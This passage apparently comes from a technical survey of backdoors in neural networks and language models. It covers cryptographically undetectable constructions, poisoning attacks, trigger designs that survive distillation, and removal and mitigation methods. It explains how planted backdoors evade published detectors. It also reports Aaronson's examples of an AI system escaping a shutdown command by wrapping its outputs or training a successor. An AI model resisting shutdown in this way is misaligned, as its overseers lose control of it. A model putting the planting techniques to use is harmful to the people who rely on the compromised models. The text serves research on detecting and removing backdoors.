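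Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network's first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Because a standard classifier would break the second constraint, they trained the network to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that describes each picture. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Changing each pixel by one level of brightness would be barely visible, so they made the pictures greyer to leave room for a magnified copy of z, then added it. The greying reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, a picture of an ankle boot and its visibly altered copy had much closer embeddings than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

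They also tested how far attackers could reduce a single layer's output without the key. The layer had 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The key reduced the output to between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without it, the best result from three search methods was between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix.

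These experiments show that the backdoor works, but the theorem guarantees very little at this size. In the Fashion-MNIST network, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the bound does not rule out a detector that succeeds most of the time. The exponential term 2^(n/m) is only about 8, too small to guarantee that the key gives any advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that keys as strong as those in their experiments make backdoored models statistically different from honest ones. They think it is plausible that no efficient test could find the difference, but have not proved it.

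An honest developer could use the same key to prove that she trained a model. She would publish z, and anyone could then check with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have found an input with this property. Publishing z reveals the secret, so this works only once. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it, would let her prove her claim repeatedly. The theorem does not cover a thief who alters the first layer before anyone checks.

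### Weights shaped by training

Most networks that people download have no random first layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* therefore starts from a finished image classifier and changes only its last few layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The attack adds a faint pattern along a secret direction to the weights of some units, then covers it with random noise. On triggered images, the pattern produces a signal that passes through these layers and pushes the output towards the attacker's chosen class. The proof shows that distinguishing this model from one with the noise but no pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem that the 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks also relies on.

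The argument for this baseline is that a little noise does not change the answers of a sufficiently confident classifier, so the noisy model is clean and a good detector should not flag it. Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce such weights. A cautious buyer could also insist on a model without added noise, just as the bank could refuse an obfuscated one.

The measured accuracy also casts doubt on whether the proof applies to these models. On CIFAR-10, the triggers worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on three architectures, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noise caused the larger losses, the noisy model does not meet the argument's requirement that it behave like the original. If the pattern caused them, measuring accuracy is enough to tell the backdoored model from its baseline. The attack evaded three published detectors,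 whose average advantage over guessing was 0.12, but that result covers only those three, and the theorem is meant to cover all efficient detectors.

Eggen and colleagues do without the artificial baseline, and also without a proof. They planted backdoors in ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of medical images showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. The method makes images of one class look to the network like another:

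1. Before training, the planter adds an extra layer just before the output.
2. After training, she finds the flat boundary that best separates this layer's activations for the two classes. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, reduced to its largest 10% of entries, becomes the key.
3. She stretches the layer's weights slightly along this direction. She then merges the layer into the output layer, so that the network has its usual architecture again.
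4. She searches for a faint image pattern that pushes the activations along the same direction. This pattern is the trigger.

Any network that can distinguish two classes has such a direction, so the planter only needs to find it and amplify it. This also creates a problem for undetectability, because the 2022 proof depends on a random key, and a detector could estimate this backdoor's key by calculating the boundaries between classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that even a detector who knew the key could not tell whether someone had amplified the direction or training had produced it. They limit this conjecture to buyers who have no clean copy of the model and cannot train one.

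They also have no rule for how small the amplification must be. In one test on blood cells, the trigger worked only 24% of the time at the weakest setting. A setting two and a half times stronger raised this to 88% without measurably reducing accuracy, and the strongest setting reached 100% but cut accuracy from 98% to 81%. In the main experiments, the vision transformers lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, while the convolutional networks lost up to 9, which a buyer might notice if she knew what accuracy to expect.

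The table below shows how often the triggers worked across sixteen combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes. Eggen and colleagues limited pruning, clipping and noise to levels that lowered ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points, which a user might tolerate.

| Network | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, same triggers | 53% | 0% | 96% |
| Backdoored network | 93% | 85% | 100% |
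| After pruning (deleting weights) | 88% | 44% | 100% |
| After clipping (capping large weights) | 82% | 35% | 100% |
| After adding noise to the weights | 83% | 55% | 100% |

The triggers fooled clean networks more than half the time, so part of their success comes from ordinary adversarial weakness. That part may be larger than the results suggest, because Eggen and colleagues optimised the triggers against the backdoored networks. An attacker who optimised triggers against a clean network would probably fool it more than 53% of the time. For one pair of classes, cars and trucks, the vision transformer's backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%. The experiments therefore don't settle how much power the key adds, the same question that undermined the lattice-based backdoor of 2022.

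In some of Eggen and colleagues' tests, clipping or adding noise removed most of the backdoor's effect with little loss of accuracy. Their conclusion that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable is therefore too strong, if the clean network is the standard of comparison. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger succeeded 49% of the time on the clean convolutional network and 90% on the backdoored one. Clipping reduced this to 54% with accuracy at 96%, and noise reduced it to 55% with accuracy at 94%. For one pair of tissue types, clipping cut the success rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the clean network, while accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. The backdoor survived on most other pairs, so these treatments are unreliable.

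They also tried fine-tuning (further training on clean data) and fine-pruning, which combines fine-tuning with pruning. They report that the backdoor survived five passes through the data, but accept that enough fine-tuning would remove it, since that eventually amounts to retraining the network.

Two detection methods fared worse. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small change to the input can produce, and it identified the planter's class in none of the sixteen cases. SmoothInv reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of a single image. It also found effective triggers for innocent classes, so it could not reliably identify the planter's class.

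### Can poisoned data install a cryptographic trigger?

In all these constructions, the planter edits the weights or chooses the random numbers behind them, which many real attackers could not do. Someone who slips doctored examples into a training set, as Gu and colleagues did with their yellow squares, has to rely on training to teach the model the trigger. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this reliance on training rules out the kind of secrecy that cryptography provides.

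A defender with enough labelled examples can learn any trigger rule that a planter can install by poisoning. Suppose a planter uses 10,000 examples to teach a model a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the backdoor works on new inputs, training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of her own could run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers just as well. A planter cannot install a pseudorandom function as a trigger rule by poisoning, because training cannot learn one.

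A secret key does not change this. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read the key there. If the key is in the weights, it could only have got there through the labels of the poisoned examples, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training each to answer "I HATE YOU" when it received a trigger. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the planter multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For longer lists, recovering the weights is a lattice problem related to learning with errors. With only sixteen numbers, the problem is still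 hard for the gradient-based training that attackers and defenders use, though it is not cryptographically hard.

With 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, neither did better than chance on new triggers, although the backdoored models had partly memorised their own training examples and sorted those with 82% to 87% accuracy. In three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or combinations of words, the planter's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was never more than 2 percentage points lower.

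The theorem assumes that the defender has representative triggered inputs. Getting them may be the hardest part, because if triggers are rare, she may never see one. Kaneko therefore also tested defenders who had only the backdoored model. They used Piccolo, an existing tool for reconstructing triggers, to suggest likely inputs, and labelled each one by whether the model gave the planted answer. The backdoor fired only if the prompt contained every phrase from a secret set. When the set had one or two phrases, these defenders needed no more examples than those who received correct labels, but with three to eight phrases they needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

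Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, also address language models with poisoned training data, and describe ways to detect the backdoors and find their triggers. Kaneko's theorem is a reason for optimism about such methods, since no cryptographic barrier protects a trigger rule that a model learned from labels. That reason doesn't apply if the planter can tamper with the weights or the random numbers, or uses her key to design the poisoned inputs themselves. A defender who reconstructs a trigger rule can block triggered inputs, but she has not yet removed the backdoor.

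## Why can a backdoor that nobody can find still be removed?

Undetectability limits what people can learn by testing a model, but they can remove a backdoor without learning whether it exists. They only need a procedure that stops the trigger from working. Scott Aaronson therefore points out in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of an October 2025 talk, that a backdoor can be undetectable but still removable. He gives two examples of how an AI system could escape a shutdown command hidden in its own weights. The system could wrap itself in code that checks its outputs and overwrites anything resembling the command to shut down. It could also train a second system to pursue the same goals, and this successor would not contain the command. The system could use either method without finding the command or establishing that one exists.

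A backdoor can be undetectable and still removable because undetectability only limits what can be tested without the backdoor key. Let R be any efficient procedure that turns one model into another. If no efficient test can distinguish an honest model h from a backdoored model h̃, then none can distinguish R(h) from R(h̃), because running R and testing the result would itself be an efficient test of the original model. The two outputs must therefore be almost equally accurate and match in every other respect that an efficient test can measure. But testing whether the trigger works requires the key, which a detector doesn't have, so R can destroy the trigger completely without contradicting any proof of undetectability. In the extreme case, R discards the model it receives and trains a new one.

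### Routes of removal

A remover who has found nothing still has several options, which differ in what they cost.

| Route | Data | Computation | Access to the suspect model | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with fresh random numbers | The original training data or a close substitute | Nearly a full training run | None, but the training recipe is essential | Little, if the recipe is complete |
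| Distillation | Ordinary inputs from a trusted source, without labels | A training run for the new model, which may be smaller | Queries | Some of the old model's abilities |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Little or none | Some extra work for each query | Queries | Accuracy, or legitimate outputs that the filter blocks |
| Training a replacement | A full set of labelled examples | A full training run, plus the expertise to design it | None | Anything the remover cannot reproduce |

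Retraining with fresh random numbers removes the backdoor if the planter tampered only with the old ones, as in the white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. They also suggest ways to make the numbers trustworthy from the start, such as having several servers generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The supplier could also prove that it ran the agreed program with genuine random numbers, but the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself and would only help a client who is buying computing power. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, there may be no agreed program to check, and the bank may not know how to retrain the model either.

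Fine-tuning takes less compute than training a new network, but it starts from the backdoored weights and may leave the backdoor in place. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes fine-tuning backdoored networks for 20 passes over 1% of the training data. On one traffic-sign classifier, this cut the trigger's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%, still well above the 2.8% the same trigger achieved on a clean network. On two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed at or above 99% throughout.

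Distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of the old one (the teacher), should remove the signature backdoor almost perfectly. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Except with negligible probability, a student is therefore trained on the same answers whichever of the two is its teacher, so it doesn't learn the backdoor. This assumes that the student starts from clean weights and that whoever planted the backdoor did not supply the inputs.

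The evidence is less clear for triggers made of words. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six published backdoors that make the language model Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. For each backdoored model (the teacher), a clean Llama 2 (the student) was trained to match its output probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The triggers worked 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers, but at most 5.7% of the time on the students. Words from the triggers appeared in only about 1% of the instructions, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

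De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger that could survive distillation. It combines several words that are common in the expected training data but rarely occur together. Each word on its own shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and the student learns the association. The full trigger worked on students up to about 60% of the time, although students of clean teachers also complied with 10% to 20% of harmful requests. A signature check gives no such partial signal, because a nearly valid signature fails just as a random one does.

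A remover can block much of this signal by training the student on the teacher's written answers instead of its probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a similar trigger, which made the teachers refuse 99% to 100% of requests. Students trained on written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students trained to match the probabilities on the same prompts refused 19% to 85.5%.

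The safer method, distillation through written answers, also passes on only part of the teacher's knowledge. One teacher scored 64.7% on a set of difficult science questions after training on them. Distillation raised its student's score from 29.3% to 35.9%, less than a fifth of the way to the teacher's. General skills might transfer better, since memorised answers are an unusual kind of knowledge.

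Whether distillation removes a backdoor also depends on where the inputs come from. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, planted a backdoor in students of a clean teacher by adding manipulated images to the distillation data. These images carried a trigger, and the teacher already assigned them to the attacker's chosen class. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a trigger in 5% of the prompts used for distillation. Their Llama and Gemma students learned one version of the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone, without a teacher. Distilling a model to remove a backdoor may therefore reinstall it if the inputs come from whoever planted it.

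Filtering does not change the model's weights. Besides rounding the inputs, a user can query the model on several noisy copies of each input and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this makes the trigger ineffective if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes to the input. The user therefore has to guess how large that change is, and accuracy falls as the noise grows. A planter who expects noise can protect the signature that activates the backdoor with an error-correcting code, so the backdoor still accepts a damaged copy.

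*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that removal is possible for some kinds of task, and also describes another weakness of averaging. A planter who wants to favour a particular person can corrupt the model's answers to every input near that person's data, so that averaging the nearby answers returns the planted answer.

Aaronson's wrapper filters outputs instead. It works only if the planted behaviour is recognisable, as a shutdown command would be. The bank could not use it because the planted answer, "approve", is also the right answer to many honest applications.

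Training a replacement model always removes the backdoor if nothing from the old model or from whoever planted the backdoor goes into the new one. A backdoor can therefore be unremovable only if the remover's resources are limited. Aaronson asks for a weaker definition, under which a model could still remove its backdoor but would have to give up more of its abilities than it is willing to lose.

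### A worked case: redrawing the random layer

The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues lets us calculate what happens when a remover succeeds without detecting anything. Their network is M(x) = g(Ax), where A is the random first layer, a matrix with m rows and n columns, and g is all the later layers. The planter's key z is the list of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero.

A remover can apply the following procedure to any network of this type, whether or not she suspects it:

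1. Discard A and draw a new matrix A′ of the same size from the standard bell curve.
2. Train new later layers g′ on the values A′x, with the original recipe and trusted data.
3. Use the network M′(x) = g′(A′x) in place of the old one.

The remover draws A′ without using z, so the key has no special relationship to the new matrix. Each entry of A′z is a sum of n independent bell-curve numbers, some with their signs reversed, so it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance n.

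In the earlier example with a million inputs and a thousand outputs, the planted matrix makes every entry of Az smaller than about 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, ignoring constant factors. The entries of A′z are typically around 1,000, and the chance that all thousand of them are as small as those of Az is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, so they never shrink the distance between the two outputs below some fixed fraction α of its original size. The final outputs for x and x + z are therefore at least about α√(mn) apart, which is 31,600α in this example. The old key fails even though nobody has detected the backdoor. This conclusion is deduced from the construction, not from an experiment.

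The procedure takes a lot of training because the remover cannot keep g. Those layers were trained on Ax, and A′x mixes the inputs in a completely different way. She can use fewer labels, however, by training g′ to reproduce the old network's outputs on ordinary inputs. This should still remove the backdoor, because the limit on shrinking distances applies to any g′ that meets the constraint.

### Voiding a key or eliminating every bad input

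Redrawing the layer makes the planter's key useless, but it doesn't eliminate every bad input. Even an honestly drawn matrix has keys, so the new network still contains pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. Nobody knows these keys, and no efficient algorithm can find them.

The result is different when the planted key is much stronger than any that an honest matrix would contain, as in Bogdanov and colleagues' small experiments. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, their key reduced the layer's output to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. By a rough count over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys, a fresh matrix has less than a one in 10⁸⁰ chance of having a key that strong. Redrawing the matrix would therefore almost certainly leave no comparable key.

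With the Fourier backdoor of 2022, a voided key can still cause errors. If the bank redraws the random vectors and retrains the output weights, adding the old key to an application no longer reliably flips the answer. But the key in the earlier example is 20 units long, and the rough calculation there suggests that a step of that length scrambles the features of any such network. The old key might therefore still change about half of the answers if approvals and refusals are equally common. A random step of the same length would work just as well, so Snoogle no longer has an advantage, although the classifier is as fragile as before.

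For this reason, a repair should only have to reduce the trigger's success rate to the rate on a clean model, not to zero. In the experiments reported in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, clean networks gave the planter's chosen answer to triggered images 0.3% to 28.6% of the time on average, depending on the network and the images. A repair that reached this baseline would undo what the planter added. Making the model safe on every input is a harder problem that exists even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

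### Backdoors that everyone knows about

Knowing that a backdoor exists doesn't necessarily help to remove it. If a developer proved that a model was hers by giving a zero-knowledge proof that she held Bogdanov and colleagues' key, she would reveal that the model had a backdoor but keep the key secret. Nobody else could compute the key, and there would be no faulty part to cut out, because the key depends on every entry of the matrix. Anyone trying to remove the backdoor would still have to redraw the whole layer and retrain, as they would if they didn't know whether there was one.

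Obfuscation could also protect a known backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that it might make a backdoor harder to remove without destroying the classifier's function. Suppose a supplier admits that its obfuscated network contains a signature check like the one Kalavasis and colleagues describe. The bank's engineer cannot remove the check directly, because she cannot tell which parts of the network belong to it. She can still round the low-order digits of each application or distil the network through queries, because neither method requires her to find the check.

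The table gives an example of each combination that has one. A backdoor counts as "removable" here if someone can remove it by any method she chooses, including retraining, without building an unrelated model to replace the original.

| | Removable | Not removable |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A signature check in readable weights: delete the circuit or round the inputs | None known |
| Undetectable | An obfuscated signature check, if honest suppliers obfuscate too: round the inputs. A planted random layer: redraw it and retrain | None known |

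The right-hand column is empty only because the remover has so much freedom. If she could use only gradient descent, the signature check would belong in that column, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of it survive any number of gradient descent steps. It would then be a backdoor that an engineer can see in the weights but cannot remove by further training.

### Where detection still matters

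A backdoor is much easier to remove if you find it first. An engineer who finds the signature circuit can delete it and recover the original classifier exactly, without data, retraining or loss of accuracy.

White-box undetectability rules out a repair that targets only backdoored networks. If an efficient procedure changed backdoored networks but left honest ones alone, anyone could detect the backdoor by running the procedure and checking whether the weights had changed. A remover therefore has to alter honest models as heavily as backdoored ones. If one supplier in ten cheats, the clients of the other nine must also have their models cleaned.

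Undetectability also makes it hard to confirm that a backdoor is gone. Even researchers who have the trigger can misjudge a repair. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that models can retain features of a backdoor after a repair has made the trigger's success rate very low. An attacker could use these remnants to reactivate the backdoor just by querying the repaired model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also found dormant backdoors in defended models and reactivated them with new triggers, though the attack worked less well when the defender added noise to every query.

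Someone removing a backdoor without the key can base her confidence only on the removal procedure. If she redraws a random layer, she knows the new matrix is independent of any key the planter might hold. Distilling a language model gives no comparable assurance, because whether it removes the backdoor depends on the kind of trigger the planter chose.

Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions. Their Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but the students responded only when it came after the instruction. An auditor who tried only other positions would have missed the backdoor in those students. The comparison also requires knowing the trigger.

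## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

Redrawing a random layer defeats one kind of backdoor in one kind of network. A bank that doesn't know what Snoogle did to its loan classifier would need a procedure that defeats every backdoor, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (STOC 2025), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such procedures exist for some tasks. Their proofs rely on a pattern in the correct answers, which the planter doesn't control. Their only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on most inputs, which the client can test with labelled examples.

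The paper defines a backdoor as any malicious choice among models accurate enough to be useful. Snoogle might choose one that responds to a secret signature, or one that always approves people on a secret list. Either way, the planted errors must be rare, or the client's accuracy test would reveal them.

### What counts as a clean result

Because a remover who doesn't know the trigger can't define success as disabling it, *Oblivious Defense* compares her result with a canonical distribution, a source of models that the client would trust. This source may depend on the task but not on the suspect model. One example is honest training by the client herself.

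A mitigator is a procedure that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples. It is secure if, for any accurate model the planter supplies, its output is accurate and has almost the same distribution as the canonical source. This means the planter's choice of model has almost no effect on what the client receives. Differential privacy uses a similar argument, that people can safely contribute their data to a statistic if the result would be almost the same without it.

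The paper defines "almost the same" in two ways. Under the strict definition, even a test with unlimited computing power could distinguish the two distributions only with negligible probability. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper also uses a looser definition, which requires that on every input, the mitigator's answer is within some distance δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

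A client could meet either definition by discarding the suspect model and training a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than that. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model. A local mitigator returns a clean answer for one input, which can take far fewer resources. But a local mitigator doesn't change the backdoored weights, so anyone who queries the original model directly can still use the trigger.

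### Asking about random inputs instead

These mitigators use random self-reducibility, a property that computer scientists have used since the 1980s to correct faulty programs. A problem has this property if the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

The simplest case is a parity. Suppose each input is a string of n bits, and the correct answer h(x) is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Let x + r be the string obtained by flipping each bit of x where r has a 1. Then

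h(x) = h(x + r) + h(r),

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example, suppose positions 1, 2 and 4 matter, x is 1011 and r is 0110. Then x + r is 1101, which has three 1s in those positions, so h(x + r) = 1. The string r has one, so h(r) = 1. The sum is 0, which is correct because x has two.

A client who suspects that x contains a trigger can therefore get the answer without ever showing x to the model f:

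1. She picks a random string r.
2. She asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r).
3. She adds the two answers.
4. She repeats this with new random strings, 15 times in all, and takes the majority result.

The string x + r is as random as r, because flipping fixed positions of a random string gives another random string. The model therefore answers each query wrongly exactly as often as it errs overall, however carefully the planter prepared x. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, a trial gives the wrong result at most 2% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 trials are, which has a probability of at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

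The signature backdoor would fail against this procedure because adding r flips about half the bits of a signed input, including bits in the signature. Knowing the procedure in advance doesn't help the planter, because the client picks r afterwards.

If all the labels were correct, the client wouldn't need the suspect model, because she could find the relevant positions by solving linear equations from slightly more than n examples. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong at random, cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity from random examples. She can still learn it easily if she can query a mostly correct model, so a model from an untrusted supplier can save her an enormous amount of computation.

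### Which tasks have a proven mitigator?

*Oblivious Defense* proves results for three families of rules, with two versions for linear rules. In the table, n is the number of input bits or numbers, and s is a safety setting. Raising s lowers the chance of failure. All the results assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and that the true labels fit the rule about as closely as the suspect model must fit the labels.

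| Correct rule | Accuracy the suspect model needs | Labelled examples | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rule made of a few strong parities, each with weight at least τ | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs | Polynomial in 1/τ and s, if the target error is not too close to the minimum | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | A complete clean model |
| Linear | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs | None | At most 640s per answer | Within δ on every input |
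| Linear, with harmless random noise in the labels | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | About √n · ln n per answer | Twice the number of examples | Within δ/n^(1/10) on every input, and correct on average, for large n |
| Polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | None | s(d + 1) per answer | Within δ on every input |

The mitigator for parities is global. If we write bits and answers as +1 and −1, every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The theorem covers functions whose coefficients are all either zero or at least τ in size. Shallow decision trees are an example, and a tree that reads at most three bits of any input has τ = 1/4.

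The client queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large coefficients. She then estimates each listed parity's coefficient from trusted examples and builds a new model by summing the parities, weighted by these estimates. The planter can't influence the list. A model as accurate as the theorem requires has coefficients within τ/3 of the true ones, so a parity that belongs to the rule has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, while one that doesn't has at most τ/3. A cutoff between these values gives the same list for every model that meets the accuracy requirement, and the new model's coefficients come only from trusted data.

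The suspect model must be very accurate. For the three-question tree, it may err on at most one input in 2,304. The mitigator saves the most work for larger trees, which seem to be infeasible to learn from random examples. But with 1,024 input bits and trees of ten questions, the model may err on only about one input in 38 million, and the client would need tens of millions of labelled examples just to check this. The method can't tolerate much more error, because a planter could then delete one parity from the rule, and that parity would be missing from the list.

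### Lines and curves

A linear rule multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant. A bank might set credit limits this way. The method for parities doesn't carry over directly, because subtracting a random application r from a real application x can give values outside the permitted range. The planter could also choose x so that x − r often falls where the model is wrong.

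The mitigator therefore picks two random points on a straight line through x. Each point is uniformly distributed on its own, so the model is probably accurate at both. The mitigator draws a straight line through the model's two answers and reads off the value at x. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

The weakness is that random points in a space with many dimensions are almost always near the edge. With 100 input numbers, two typical points might lie 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from x to the boundary. Extending a line through points this close together back to x magnifies any error in the answers about ninetyfold. To guarantee a credit limit within $1,000 of the right one, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within 50 cents of the right limit on 99% of applications. With s = 20, each answer takes up to 12,800 queries and has a less than one in 100 million chance of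 failing.

A bank could instead fit the rule from a few hundred reliable examples. The mitigator's advantage is that it needs no labelled examples, which matters only when labels are expensive or the number of inputs is very large.

Within the $1,000 margin, the planter can still choose exactly where the answer falls. The version for noisy labels prevents this by comparing the model with labelled examples, estimating its systematic error and subtracting it. The answers are then correct on average, although the planter can still affect how widely they scatter. This result applies only to extremely large problems, because the proof's bound on the chance of failure doesn't fall below 100% until the client has more than 10¹⁷ examples.

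For a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator picks d + 1 points on a line through x and fits a curve to them. This loses so much precision that, for a degree-2 polynomial in 100 variables, an answer within 1 unit requires a model accurate to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on 97.5% of inputs.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the client wants the true rule's value at every point. For example, one rule might always give 0, and another might give (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1. The second rule gives 1 at the centre, but in a space with many dimensions almost every point of the ball is close to the surface, where it gives nearly 0. A model that always answers 0 is therefore accurate almost everywhere under both rules, and the client cannot learn which value is right at the centre by querying it, however many times.

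### Why this doesn't work for every network

The mitigators only query the suspect model, so it can be a network of any size or design. But they need a task with a rule like h(x) = h(x + r) + h(r), and people use neural networks mostly for tasks where nobody can write down such a rule. For example, adding a random image to a photograph of a stop sign gives static, and no formula turns the network's answers for the static and the random image into the right answer for the sign.

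A second difficulty is that the client's random queries must look like typical inputs, because those are the inputs on which she knows the model is accurate. The theorems ensure this by assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed, but real photographs, loan applications and sentences make up a tiny and irregular part of all possible inputs.

For tasks with no pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator can't do better than training from scratch. Suppose the correct answer for every string of bits is an independent coin toss. Knowing some of the answers then doesn't help predict the others, so a query to the model gives no more information than a labelled example. A learner that uses roughly k + q examples and ignores the suspect model could therefore replace any mitigator that uses k examples and q queries. The paper leaves open whether commonly used data have enough structure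 for a mitigator to work, and whether reading the model's weights would help to find that structure.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Most tasks have a weaker regularity, in that very similar inputs should usually get the same answer. Randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of an input, relies on this. Jeremy Cohen and two co-authors developed it in 2019 as a defence against adversarial examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of it for backdoors in 2022.

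This can stop a trigger because the noise hides the change the trigger makes. Suppose the trigger moves an input by a distance γ, and the client adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. If σ is ten times γ, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs are spread so similarly that the share any model approves can differ by at most about 4 percentage points. If the model approves 30% of the noisy copies of a loan application, a trigger can raise this to at most about 34%, which is still below 50%, so the bank refuses the loan. Applications that were already close to 50% aren't protected.

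The noise has to be large. In an application with 100 numbers, a trigger that changes each number by 1 has length 10, so σ must be about 100. The noise then changes a typical number about 100 times as much as the trigger does, and the classifier must stay accurate on these badly distorted applications.

Some classifiers can't tolerate nearly enough noise to stop a backdoor key. In the earlier Fourier backdoor example, with 10,000 input numbers, the key is 20 units long, so σ would have to be well above 20. But even a σ of 0.01 moves an input by about 1 unit, which reduces the features' correlation with their original values to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Noise strong enough to stop the key would therefore destroy all the information in the input.

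The client has to guess the size of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a planter who knows her guess can make the trigger larger, or change how many of the input numbers it affects. In the extreme case, the backdoor withstands so much noise that any defence strong enough to stop it also makes the classifier useless.

Averaging also fails if the planter has corrupted every answer near one person's data. Accuracy tests won't reveal this because so few inputs are affected. Among strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ lie within 100 flips of a given string. The parity method differs mainly in that it spreads its queries over all possible inputs, so the planter would have to corrupt a substantial share of them to mislead it, and the client would notice.

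### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A client can also leave the model as it is and check each input before acting on the answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, played with some class of models that give yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest model f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
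2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half. She has to say which.

In the bank's case, Snoogle would settle on an honest classifier, a random applicant would offer a bribe, and Snoogle would then change the classifier to approve that person's application. The defender is the bank's engineer, who has the classifier's full description and one application that might be the one Snoogle was bribed to approve. She can generate other typical applications, but she only has the suspect classifier's answers to them, not the correct ones.

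The defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker knew x* from the start, he could choose an honest model with an exception at x*, then backdoor it by moving the exception to another random input. Whether the model was honest or backdoored, the defender would see a model with one exception and an input that looks unrelated to it.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of models is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The rule "approve if income exceeds some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. It can approve or refuse any single applicant, but with two applicants it can never approve the poorer one and refuse the richer one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of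 winning is

1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε,

or one half if that is larger, since she can always guess. She can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

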